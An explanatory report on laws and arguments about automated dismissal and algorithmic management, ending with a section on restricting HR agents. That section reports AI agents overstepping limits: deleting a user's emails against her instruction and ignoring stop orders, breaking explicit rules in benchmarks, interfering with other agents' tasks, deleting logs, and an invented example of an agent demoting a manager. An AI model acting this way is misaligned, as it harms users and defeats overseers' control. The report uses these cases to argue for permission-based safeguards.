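Illinois added its rules to the state's Human Rights Act. An employer may not use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Workers complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and can eventually go to court. If Marcus worked in Illinois, his employer would have to tell him that AI played a part in dismissals, but the law would not get him his job back, because an error caused by a faulty scanner is not discrimination.

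California passed a law on automated dismissal on its second attempt. The legislature approved the first bill, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because he thought its notice rules were too broad. HR Dive reports that the bill would have required employers to tell workers in advance about their use of automated decision systems, and to tell dismissed workers if they had relied mainly on such a system to make the decision.

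Newsom signed a narrower successor on 30 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use the result if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee then gets a separate written notice with the decision, naming someone to contact, and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. The act doesn't define "primarily", so employers and courts will probably argue over its meaning.

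The corroboration rule has a large gap because it lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the result instead of personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. In Marcus's case, a supervisor could open the scanner records, see 86 parcels an hour and honestly confirm the score. A supervisor who counted the parcels that left Marcus's station would find the fault. Either check would satisfy the act as written, which doesn't require the supervisor to ask Marcus anything.

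The act also covers fewer systems than its nickname suggests. Its definition excludes databases and identity and access management tools, and includes only computation derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. A program that ends a contract because a date has passed, as in Ibrahim Diallo's case, would probably not be covered.

Earlier drafts of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) covered the deactivation of app workers' accounts, entitled workers to a copy of 12 months of their data, and let them sue for damages. The final act dropped these provisions and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. If they show that an employer used an automated system in a decision the act covers, the employer has to prove that it complied or that the system wasn't the main basis for the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend,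 But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, lists reinstatement among the possible remedies.

The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose corroborating a dismissal takes an hour of a manager's time at $50, and skipping that step counts as one violation per dismissal. An employer that cared only about money would then skip it if it put the chance of getting caught below 10%. That threshold would be lower still once legal fees and other damages are included. So the deterrent depends mostly on how often the state investigates. Workers may not know there is anything to report, since an employer that skipped the review might well skip the notice too.

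SB 947 leaves in place California's separate privacy rules, which apply to larger businesses and to businesses that handle a lot of personal data. These rules cover pay, work assignments and independent contractors, all of which SB 947 mostly leaves out. People can opt out of an automated decision, but for a dismissal the business can instead offer an appeal to someone with the power to overturn it. For work allocation and pay, the business can refuse the opt-out if the system works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules don't apply when a person who understands the system's output weighs it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is fairly demanding, and closer to the one the Amsterdam appeal court applied to Uber than to SB 947's corroboration requirement. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules.

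Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never applied it. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge went ahead (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature then repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May. The new act generally covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

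Colorado's 2024 law would have required employers to manage the risk of discrimination in advance. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the new law instead requires them to give people disclosures, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a chance to correct data and meaningful human review. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas, including employment, so a manager's signature is less likely to exempt a decision than under Article 22 of the GDPR. Ogletree, an employment law firm, points out that the new law gives these rights to employees, whom Colorado's general privacy law excludes. The 2024 law left enforcement to the state's attorney general, and the new one probably does too.

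Of the four laws, Colorado's would probably help Marcus most. He could learn that the company had counted 86 parcels an hour, correct the figure and have a person review the decision, though only after losing his job. The law would help Stephen Normandin less, even if it covered him, because correcting the data would not have added a record of the locked gates.

None of these state laws abolishes at-will employment. In California, a company that found out about the broken scanner could not dismiss Marcus based on his score, but in principle it could still dismiss him without giving a reason. If it did so the next day, an investigator would look closely at the timing.

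Congress could override state AI laws, and the technology industry has lobbied for this, but it doesn't appear to have done so as of early December 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a court could still strike one down. Illinois's law looks safer than most because it mainly applies an old ban on discrimination to new software.

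### City laws for app workers

Drivers and couriers usually count as independent contractors, so most American employment law doesn't protect them. Some cities have responded with rules on deactivation that give these workers more protection than an ordinary employee has against dismissal.

Seattle's ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies to companies with at least 250 app workers worldwide, such as Uber Eats and Instacart, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. The Washington State law described earlier covers ride-hailing drivers instead. Under the ordinance, a company must have a reasonable written policy, give 14 days' notice in most cases, hand over the records it relied on and have a person review the deactivation. It also can't deactivate someone solely because of a figure derived from customer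 ratings, according to Courthouse News' *Uber, Instacart fail in bid to block Seattle gig worker protections*.

A courier who earns $150 a day and clears up an error during those 14 days keeps the $2,100 that a two-week deactivation would have cost.

Uber and Instacart asked a federal court to block the ordinance on free speech grounds. The court refused, and a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld the refusal on 4 March 2026 in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026). The ruling let the city keep enforcing the ordinance but did not end the case. *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (Morse, 2026) reports that in June the city was urging the Ninth Circuit not to reconsider.

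New York City's Local Law 52 of 2026 goes further, at least on paper. It bars large ride-hailing companies from deactivating a driver without just cause or a genuine economic reason, unless another law requires it. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024), drivers get advance notice except in cases such as fraud, account sharing or alleged violence. The company has to prove that it had just cause, and a driver can sue. Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* reports that the council member behind the law put the number of drivers at almost 100,000.

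The law's start date was 28 July 2026, but Uber and Lyft sued in June to stop it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Requirements for High-Volume For-Hire Vehicle Services and Protections for Drivers* (2026), which proposed rules to implement the law, was open for comment until 5 August, after the start date. A driver would be unwise to rely on the law without checking what the court has done. A similar bill for delivery workers, introduced in 2025, is still in committee, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1332* (2025).

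Since 2021, New York has also required just cause to dismiss one group of ordinary employees, workers at large fast-food chains. The law treats a cut of 15% or more in a worker's regular hours much like a dismissal, so it can apply when a scheduling program gradually reduces their shifts.

### Australia's unfair deactivation claims

Australia has a similar national law. Since 26 February 2025, people who have worked regularly through a platform for at least six months have been able to bring an unfair deactivation claim to the Fair Work Commission, the country's employment tribunal. They have 21 days to apply.

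The commission considers whether the platform had a valid reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct. It also checks whether the platform followed a government code, which requires platforms to explain their reasons, allow a response and let the worker deal with a person. A worker who wins can get the account back along with lost pay. The commission can't award compensation in place of the account, even if the worker has found other work and doesn't want to return.

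In Neddra Lira's case, an Australian tribunal would have asked which of Amazon's terms she had broken, and would probably have considered her punctured tyre. It would not have needed to decide whether a person or an algorithm closed her account.

Australian employees have had similar protection for much longer. The commission can find a dismissal unfair if it was harsh, unjust or unreasonable, so it can rule against a dismissal that was too heavy a penalty for a real fault. Employees qualify after six months, or after a year in a small business.

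### What the ILO adopted in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding global standard on platform work. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, and that Australia voted in favour, the United States and New Zealand voted against, and the UK abstained.

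An adopted convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and they then have to put it into practice through their own laws or agreements, according to ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still asking their government to ratify Convention No. 193, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The negotiators ran out of time to finish a recommendation that would have given governments more detailed guidance.

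The convention covers the self-employed as well as employees. Under Article 13, platforms must tell workers, before they start work, about automated systems that monitor them, evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. Under Article 15, a worker can ask for a written explanation of a significant adverse decision, and for a review "as appropriate" if the decision withholds pay, suspends or closes an account, or ends the work. The article also requires governments to ensure "appropriate human involvement".

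That wording is open to interpretation. The labour law scholar De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a review must be done by a person who can examine the facts and reverse the outcome, because software that reapplied the same logic to the same data would not be reviewing anything. His reading seems the better one, but he discloses that he assisted the workers' side during the negotiations. The employers' and workers' spokespeople settled this article in private, so there is little record of what they meant. Even on his reading, the review happens only if the worker asks for it, and Article 15 does not require the platform to wait before closing the account.

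Article 17 prohibits deactivation on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". De Stefano thinks "unlawful" can include groundless or arbitrary decisions, since these conflict with the legal principle of good faith. A platform would argue that a groundless deactivation is lawful wherever a company may end a contract without a reason. If courts agree, the article will add the least protection in countries where workers are already the most exposed.

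Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* proposes using the convention's rights to explanation and human review as a benchmark for ordinary workplaces too, because an office worker can know as little about a score as a courier does. The ILO already has a stronger standard for dismissals. Its Convention No. 158, from 1982, requires employers to have a valid reason for dismissing an employee and normally to let the employee answer allegations about conduct or performance first. About three dozen countries have ratified it, but the United States has not.

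### Who is liable when an agent acts?

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The employer gave it access to the records and is responsible for what it does with them, as it would be for a payroll clerk's mistake. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice to a customer, and the tribunal rejected the argument. An employer that blamed its software for an unlawful dismissal would probably lose that argument too.

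The law is much less settled on whether the vendor is also liable. The leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns hiring, and there seems to be no comparable ruling about existing staff. Derek Mobley and other job applicants say Workday's screening software rejected them disproportionately because of age, race or disability. Workday contests the claims. It did not employ the applicants or offer them the jobs, so the case depends largely on whether a software company can be liable at all.

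The applicants argue that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent. They say that a company that takes over the job of rejecting applicants must follow discrimination law as well. The court let this theory proceed in 2024 with the EEOC's support. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid loopholes, since a vendor could otherwise sort thousands of people for hundreds of employers without answering to anyone.

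In May 2025 the court also let other applicants join the age claim. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let applicants sue over disparate impact, as HR Dive reports. That defence would not work against existing staff, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that employees can bring such claims.

The latest major ruling, in a lawsuit over Workday's software, came in June 2026. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, even for people who lived and applied elsewhere, because they allege that the software made its decisions from California. It also held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination. The court was deciding only which claims could continue, and has not ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

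If the theory survives, a vendor's liability will depend largely on what its product does. When a manager types a request and Workday's agent fills in the job change, the manager has made the decision, and the vendor looks much like the maker of a form. It would be different if a vendor's system scored warehouse staff and started dismissals itself, because the employer would have handed over the judgement as well as the data entry. The employer would normally remain liable in both cases. A contract can settle which company ends up paying, but it can't take away a worker's claim. Duane Morris advises employers to check their contracts.

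Vendor liability still wouldn't help Marcus. It adds a second company that he could sue for discrimination, and nobody discriminated against him.

### Three ways to protect a worker

Most of these laws use one of three methods or a mixture of them. Marcus's case shows how they differ.

| Method | Examples | What it does for Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban decisions made without a person | EU Platform Work Directive, SB 947 | A manager has to take part, but may approve the same wrong figure |
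| Require notice and an appeal | Colorado, Convention No. 193 | He can find out about the figure and challenge it, usually after losing his job |
| Require a fair reason, whoever decides | Montana, Australia, Germany | The company has to justify the dismissal, and a broken scanner won't do |

A ban on decisions made without human review can stop a mistake before it costs anyone money, and it is fairly easy to enforce against a company that has no reviewers. But the obvious way to comply is to add a person who clicks "approve", and the evidence on human review suggests that such a person may correct very little. A ban also doesn't protect workers from a manager who dismisses someone on a whim.

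Appeals work well for mistakes that the worker can identify. But they leave the effort to the worker, and people who are wrongly dismissed and never appeal stay out of work. Seattle reduces this problem by requiring notice before deactivation.

One big advantage of requiring a fair reason for an automated dismissal is that nobody has to prove how much the software contributed, a question the Amsterdam drivers spent years fighting over in court. A company that can't explain its score will struggle to defend a dismissal based on it. The process can still be slow, and a packer who needs his wages on Friday might prefer a competent reviewer this week to a tribunal in six months.

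Employers also object that such rules make them reluctant to hire, and there is some evidence for this. David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab studied exceptions to at-will employment created by American state courts. In 2006 they reported that one exception, which treats an employer's assurances about job security as an implied contract, reduced employment by 0.8% to 1.7%. They found no robust effect from two other exceptions. None of the three was as broad as German or Australian law, so the study doesn't show how a general fair-reason rule would affect employment in the United States.

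Fair-reason laws also tend to focus on dismissal. A shop worker who loses $33 a week to early finishes, rounding and a lower rate could rarely use such a law, and New York's rule for fast-food workers is unusual in covering hours. Notice and explanation may be more useful for changes like these. Colorado's law and California's privacy rules cover pay, so from January 2027 some workers will be able to ask how software calculated their pay.

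## Which personnel decisions should be reserved for people?

Unions and employers made most of the arguments about which decisions need a person while fighting over two California bills on automated dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 and signed the narrower SB 947. The two sides agreed on more than the fight would suggest.

### Why unions want a person to decide

Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote both bills, argued that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around", according to his office. A coalition of unions and privacy groups, quoted in the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 947, wrote that employers have always tried to raise output and cut costs, but that the new systems add power, speed, scale and secrecy. A harsh supervisor can hurt a few dozen people, who at least know who is responsible, while a faulty dismissal rule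 can affect workers at every site on the same night, and they may not know the rule exists.

The coalition also objected to punishing people for what software predicts they will do. The committee's examples of predictive software include Perceptryx, which flags groups or locations that seem likely to unionise. Someone who loses work because of a forecast has not done anything yet, so they have no accusation to answer and no evidence could clear them.

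Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a labour law scholar at Oxford, supports a similar rule for different reasons. In *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2023), he and his colleagues treat the loss of human agency as a harm in itself, alongside the loss of privacy, and propose a ban on fully automated terminations. They would supplement the ban with consultation before an employer introduces a system, impact assessments, and a right to human review after a decision.

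The union coalition's evidence on how common the problem is looks weaker than its argument. It cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, as showing that 60% of managers use AI to make critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. The Washington Post's *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same survey differently. It reports that more than 60% of managers used AI to inform decisions about staff, which could mean drafting a performance review, and that over half of those managers used it to help decide raises, promotions or layoffs. So between about 30% and 60% of the managers surveyed used AI for such decisions. Around 20% of the managers who used AI often let it decide without human input, which is still a lot of managers if the survey is representative.

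### Why employers want the rule to fit the risk

In his veto message for SB 7, Newsom agreed that unregulated software can harm workers, but he objected that the bill required notices from any business using "even the most innocuous tools" while failing to deal directly with misuse. For example, the bill would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input, which Newsom thought would take away a useful way to reward good workers. He wanted the law to address the specific situations in which ratings are unfair. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he also thought the state's coming privacy rules already "partially covered" some uses. Those rules, which rely largely on notice, opt-outs and appeals, are the closest thing to an alternative in his message.

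A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made similar points against SB 947. It argued that the bill covered low-risk software in every industry, and that any misstep could bring a costly lawsuit for even the smallest employer. But it also wrote that it appreciated concerns about employers disciplining or dismissing workers "solely based on automated tools". Workday's Aashna Kircher went further, telling the Washington Post that AI "can't make decisions around people's performance" and that a person should have the final say. So hardly anyone in this dispute defended dismissing workers without a person involved, and employers were mostly defending the use of software for smaller decisions.

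McNerney dropped the advance notice and the limit on customer ratings from the second bill. It is hard to know whether this is why Newsom changed his mind. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had told Newsom his choices on nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign, and they got seven of the nine.

The employers' approach makes good sense for a program that suggests who should cover the till. Its weakness is that it usually measures risk one decision at a time. The shop worker lost $1,670 in a year through changes that each looked trivial, and a right to appeal does little for someone who hasn't noticed such changes.

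### How fair are managers?

The business coalition also warned that SB 947 would discourage tools that "can help combat bias in decision making". It didn't develop the point, but the argument is serious. If managers are inconsistent or prejudiced, a law that keeps them in charge may protect the prejudice.

There is good evidence that performance ratings often reflect the rater more than the person being rated. In 2000, Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff analysed ratings of about 4,500 managers by their bosses, peers and subordinates. The raters' individual habits explained 62% of the variation in scores in one data set and 53% in the other, while the performance of the person being rated explained only about a fifth to a quarter. These ratings were for staff development, so the raters may have taken less care than they would over a dismissal.

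Emilio Castilla (2008) found that women and members of ethnic minorities at a large American company got smaller raises than white men with the same performance scores, even in the same job and under the same supervisor. Laura Giuliano, David Levine and Jonathan Leonard (2011) used changes of manager at hundreds of stores of an American retailer to study dismissals, promotions and resignations. Employees usually did better on these outcomes when their manager was of the same race.

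Paul Meehl showed in 1954 that simple statistical models predicted psychological outcomes better than experts did, and later researchers found the same for academic performance, parole violations and hiring.

Requiring a person to decide can do harm through leniency as well as harshness. Amazon's warehouse managers could stop a warning if a worker's explanation satisfied them. That discretion helps workers who have a good reason, but it also lets managers believe some workers more readily than others. A program that disregards all explanations at least avoids this unequal treatment.

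But applying the same rule to everyone is fair only if the rule is based on the right things. The Assembly committee describes a company whose delivery vans had AI cameras that marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result. The cameras may well have applied this rule to every driver in the same way. Software can also learn prejudice from past decisions. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring tool after finding that it excluded women. This happened because the company had trained the tool on ten years of applications that came mostly from men.

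Meehl's result is also about prediction, and dismissal for misconduct is only partly a prediction. An employer has to establish what happened and then decide what the person deserves. No later outcome can show whether that decision was correct, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to make it more accurately.

Managers can also improve. The company Castilla studied later made managers accountable for their pay decisions and those decisions more transparent to senior staff. In 2015 he reported that the pay gap had shrunk. The evidence on managers supports checking their decisions much more strongly than it supports handing those decisions to software.

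### What people perceive as fair

Even software that removed a manager's prejudice might strike workers as unfair. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports five experiments on this. In one, 199 people recruited online read about a company where either an algorithm or the division managers chose which half of the workforce to promote or lay off. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the managers' decisions 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm's 4.21. They assumed the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude. The second assumption explained part of the difference in ratings.

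In a larger experiment, 1,654 employees of a private university read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The algorithm again scored slightly lower than a human resources team (3.35 versus 3.52). The gap was slightly larger between a process based on numbers such as hours worked (3.30) and one based on qualities such as potential for growth (3.58). An employer may therefore gain very little by replacing an algorithm with a team that judges employees by hours worked.

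Newman and colleagues also tested decision processes that combined people and software. Letting staff adjust an algorithm's bonus decisions by up to 10% did little to make the process seem fair. People thought the process was fairer when staff decided first and could then consult an algorithm. In another experiment, employees could record a video giving context for their year, and the algorithm and the manager evaluated the same material. Participants still rated the manager as fairer, by 4.35 to 3.87.

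Most of these people were judging decisions that would never affect them, and they were judging the algorithms of 2020. A language model can read an explanation about a locked gate, so the belief that software ignores context may fade as people get used to such models. For now the belief seems fairly widespread. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower perceived fairness and trust, although this depended on the kind of interaction and how much of the decision the algorithm made.

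Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found nearly the opposite for decisions that go against people. Across six experiments with 2,794 participants, people who imagined such a decision thought it fairer when it came from AI than from a person. They believed that AI has no emotions, and so no grudges. Reminding them that AI can be biased weakened the effect. Perhaps the results differ because participants had different worries, both of which a dismissal can raise. Several of Choi and Chao's scenarios involved disputes or blame at work, where the obvious fear is favouritism. Newman and colleagues mostly asked about performance evaluations, where the fear is that something important will be left out.

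People can also accept an evaluation as fair when they have reason to question it. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), participants worked for about 40 minutes in the video game Minecraft under human or software managers. The software's evaluations differed significantly from human assessments and from the workers' own view of their skills, but the workers tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. Under one of the software managers, the gap between its evaluation and the workers' own barely affected how fair they felt it was, though the gap did matter when a human delivered evaluations based on the same software's recommendations. If this carries over to real jobs, workers may challenge a bad score less often when it comes from a machine.

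Perceptions are therefore a poor guide to which decisions are fair. They still matter, because a worker who thinks a process is unfair may leave, and one who wrongly trusts it may never appeal.

### If software made fewer mistakes than managers

People give three reasons for wanting a human to decide: fewer mistakes, respect for the worker, and someone who has to answer for the result. Better software would affect each reason differently.

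Suppose that out of every 1,000 dismissals, managers get 50 wrong and software gets only 20 wrong. Avoiding mistakes would then be a reason to let the software decide, because 30 more people would lose their jobs unfairly if managers did. A person could still help by checking the software's proposals. A reviewer who could cancel dismissals but not start them couldn't add to the 20 mistakes, and would halve them by catching ten. But reviewers often defer to software, so they may not catch that many.

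Even a human check that prevents wrongful dismissals can reintroduce prejudice. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrongly dismissed people work days and 10 work nights. The reviewer knows the day staff better and saves the jobs of eight day workers but only two night workers. The night workers have a real grievance, even though nobody is worse off than if the software had decided alone.

Respect depends less on accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems with randomly varied features. Having a human make the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%. A right to have a person re-examine a rejection added 16 points. There seems to be no comparable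 experiment with existing staff.

Applicants valued that right about as much in systems that made few mistakes as in systems that made more. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more where mistakes were more common, so the result fits the idea that people want a hearing partly for its own sake. But the job seekers didn't know how often a re-examination would succeed, and even the best system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified people, so the experiment can't show what they would want from near-perfect software. The value they placed on a human decision-maker was not as steady across systems, so it may depend on the error rate.

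Respect requires someone to listen to the worker and be open to changing their mind. A manager who signs a decision without reading it is no more respectful than leaving the decision to a program. Some workers would also rather be judged by software than by a boss who dislikes them. Respect is therefore a clearer reason to give workers access to a person than to impose one on everybody.

Even excellent software will sometimes dismiss the wrong person, so someone will still need to answer for the result however much accuracy improves. The employer is legally responsible in any case, but a company's liability doesn't give a worker anyone to question. Having a named executive answer for the rule may be enough for minor decisions, but not for dismissals, because telling a wrongly dismissed worker that the system is right 98% of the time doesn't justify the mistake. Somebody has to be able to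 explain why that particular worker was dismissed, and to face consequences if the explanation is bad.

### A test with four parts

These arguments suggest four questions about any personnel decision. How much would a mistake hurt the worker, counting similar decisions over the past year? Could the employer fully undo the mistake? Does the decision require judgment, or facts that aren't in the records? Would the worker find out about the decision in time to contest it, with a realistic chance of success?

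Judgment is the hardest of these to assess from a distance. John Hausknecht, a human resources professor at Cornell, told the Washington Post that software can capture what an employee produced more easily than how they did it. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) makes a similar point about mentoring and informal leadership, which are rarely recorded as numbers. Sometimes a score measures something other than what it is meant to. A Kaiser worker who answers patients' calls told Johnson that she had struggled with software that scores her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice.

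Software can reasonably act alone when a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, the decision needs little judgment, and the worker can contest it. When a mistake would cause serious harm that the employer can't fully repair, a person should make the decision before it takes effect, however accurate the software is. Many decisions fall between these cases, and a person should take over at the point where the possible harm, the difficulty of undoing it, the need for judgment, or the difficulty of contesting the decision becomes worrying.

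| Decision | Harm from a mistake | Can the employer undo it? | Judgment needed | Can the worker contest it in time? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave approval | Small, and mostly to colleagues | Yes, until the worker makes plans | Little | Rarely needs to | Software, if enough staff remain |
| Leave refusal | Anything from small to severe | Not once the date has passed | Often a lot | Only if the answer comes early | A person |
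| Shift cut | Small once, large if repeated | Yes, with back pay | Little | Seldom worth the effort | Software up to a limit, then a person |
| Title change | None to severe | Usually | Depends on what the title controls | Only if the worker hears of it | Software for a label, a person for a real change of job |
| Access suspension | Small if pay continues | Usually | Little at first, then a lot | Not beforehand | Software for a few hours, then a person |
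| Dismissal | Severe | Rarely in full | A lot | Seldom before losing pay | A person, in advance |

Employers would have an interest in calling every decision minor. It would be safer to agree with staff on what counts as minor before the software goes into use than to let a manager or the agent classify each case as it comes up.

### Six decisions

Approving leave and refusing it have very different consequences. A program can check that a worker has enough days left and that enough colleagues will be in. If it wrongly approves the request, the others have a busier day. Luna granted days off even when this closed the shop, which shows why the staffing check matters.

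Refusing a leave request can make someone miss their mother's funeral, and a different day off later doesn't repair that. The software may not have the reason for the request, and the worker may not want to type it into a form. Software can still show workers that they have no days left, but a person should be the one to refuse, because a person can also offer unpaid leave or find someone to swap shifts.

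Shift cuts are difficult because they add up. One early finish costs the shop worker $8 and hardly justifies a manager's attention. An employer could let software cut up to 2% of a worker's monthly hours and send anything beyond that to a person. The exact percentage matters less than counting the cuts together. At 25 hours a week, 2% is a little over two hours a month. Her early finishes add up to an hour a week, so a manager would have to look at them in the third week, long before they had cost her $800.

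When a job title changes, the employer has to check what else the edit alters. Software can safely correct "Snr Analyst" to "Senior Analyst" in a directory automatically. Moving a dean to a teaching post looks like the same kind of edit, but she could lose authority, access and future pay. If the software can't distinguish between the two, it should treat the change as serious.

Letting software act before a person reviews the case is easiest to justify when the decision is to suspend access. If someone has stolen an employee's password, waiting until Monday for a manager could expose every customer's records. The software can lock the account at once, as long as a person reviews the case within hours and the employee is still paid. A courier who works through a platform can't earn without their account, so locking it stops their income immediately. A person should normally decide before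 a courier's account is locked. When the danger is too urgent for that, the platform should pay the courier for the time lost if the suspicion proves wrong.

Dismissal does badly on all four questions. Ibrahim Diallo's employer reversed his termination within weeks, but he left anyway because he had gone without pay and his colleagues had grown suspicious. Cases that look automatic can also depend on facts that aren't in the record. A worker who has missed ten shifts without calling may have quit, or may be unconscious in hospital. An expired contract needs the same caution, because someone may have forgotten to renew it.

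Even when dismissal is reserved for people, software could help check that managers are fair. It could be most useful after a manager has examined the records, heard the worker and reached a provisional view. It could then find other employees who did the same thing and show the manager what happened to them. If the manager was about to fire one person for four late arrivals but had excused a friend on the staff for six, the manager would have to explain the difference to someone else before going ahead.

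## How can an agent be prevented from completing a serious action alone?

An employer that wants people to decide on demotions and dismissals can instruct the agent not to make them, or it can withhold the permission to make them. An instruction is part of a language model's input, and the model may follow it at one step but not at another. A permission is a setting in the personnel system, and a separate program checks it every time a change is submitted. If the permission is missing, the change fails whatever the model outputs.

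### Why an instruction is weaker

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Yue explains that her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost her instruction. She sent three stop orders from her phone, which had no effect, and then ran to the computer. Fortune (2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

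A model can also break an instruction it still has. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, a 2026 benchmark, tested conflicts between a written procedure and a user's remembered wishes. It reports that even the most compliant model broke an explicit rule telling it to follow the procedure in 10% of conflicts over permission. The model's compliance in the other 90% is also worrying, because that one added line removed most of its caution. Without the rule, it followed the procedure in only 28% of these conflicts and usually refused irreversible actions that the user had forbidden, such as deleting accounts.

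Sometimes the agent lacks the facts it needs to apply a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested 60 such cases, and each model broke the policy in at least 54 of them. Adding the organisation's rules to the prompt helped, but inconsistently. The same problem could easily occur with personnel records, since an agent told never to cut anyone's pay may not see that a job title belongs to a lower pay grade.

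A run of correct actions can make a wrong one more likely, at least in small models. In one example from *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), a model properly sent out two email addresses and then sent a restricted one. When it was first asked two questions about room numbers instead, it refused to send the restricted address. An agent that has just corrected 30 job titles might similarly be more likely to change a 31st that it should leave alone.

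Newer models seem to respect limits better. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks on a shared system. Each agent had permission to interfere with the other's work but had not been assigned to do so. When the agents were competing and a menu listed the interfering action along with its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 trials. Two later models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never did so in 100 trials. That is a big improvement, but zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. An employer may also switch models, or the vendor may update the current one, but neither change gives the agent a permission it lacks.

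### A request to tidy the organisation chart

In this invented example, Nadia runs the maintenance team at a company with 600 employees. When she went on parental leave, the HR department moved her four staff to her deputy, Tom, in the personnel record. She has since returned and manages them again, but the record still lists them under Tom. An HR manager now asks an agent to "tidy the organisation chart", and it proposes 40 changes.

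| Proposed change | Agent's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 37 corrections such as "Snr" to "Senior" | Inconsistent spelling | Staff directory only |
| Nadia moves from Maintenance Manager to Senior Technician | Nobody reports to her | Her pay falls from £52,000 to £44,000, and she loses her team's records and the authority to approve purchases |
| Tom becomes Nadia's manager | He appears to run the team | He starts approving changes to her record |
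| The Maintenance department becomes Facilities | The company website uses that name | 30 people may lose their accounts |

The agent has a reason for every change, but its reason for Nadia's demotion is based on an error in the record. The HR manager never asked for a demotion, and the agent may not have classified this edit as one.

Vague requests like this one are a known hazard. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, describes an agent asked to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

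### Read-only access and named fields

The safest starting point is an agent that can read the chart but can't change anything. It gives the HR manager a list of 40 suggestions. The manager could still trust the list and enter the demotion. This is also a poor use of an agent, because the manager has to make the 37 harmless corrections by hand.

The next step is to let the agent write to named fields only. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task requires. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, lists least privilege as a control and explicitly applies it to programs that act on a user's behalf. If the agent can edit only the title field in the staff directory, the 37 corrections go through. The other three changes fail because they involve Nadia's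 job profile, her reporting line and the department's name.

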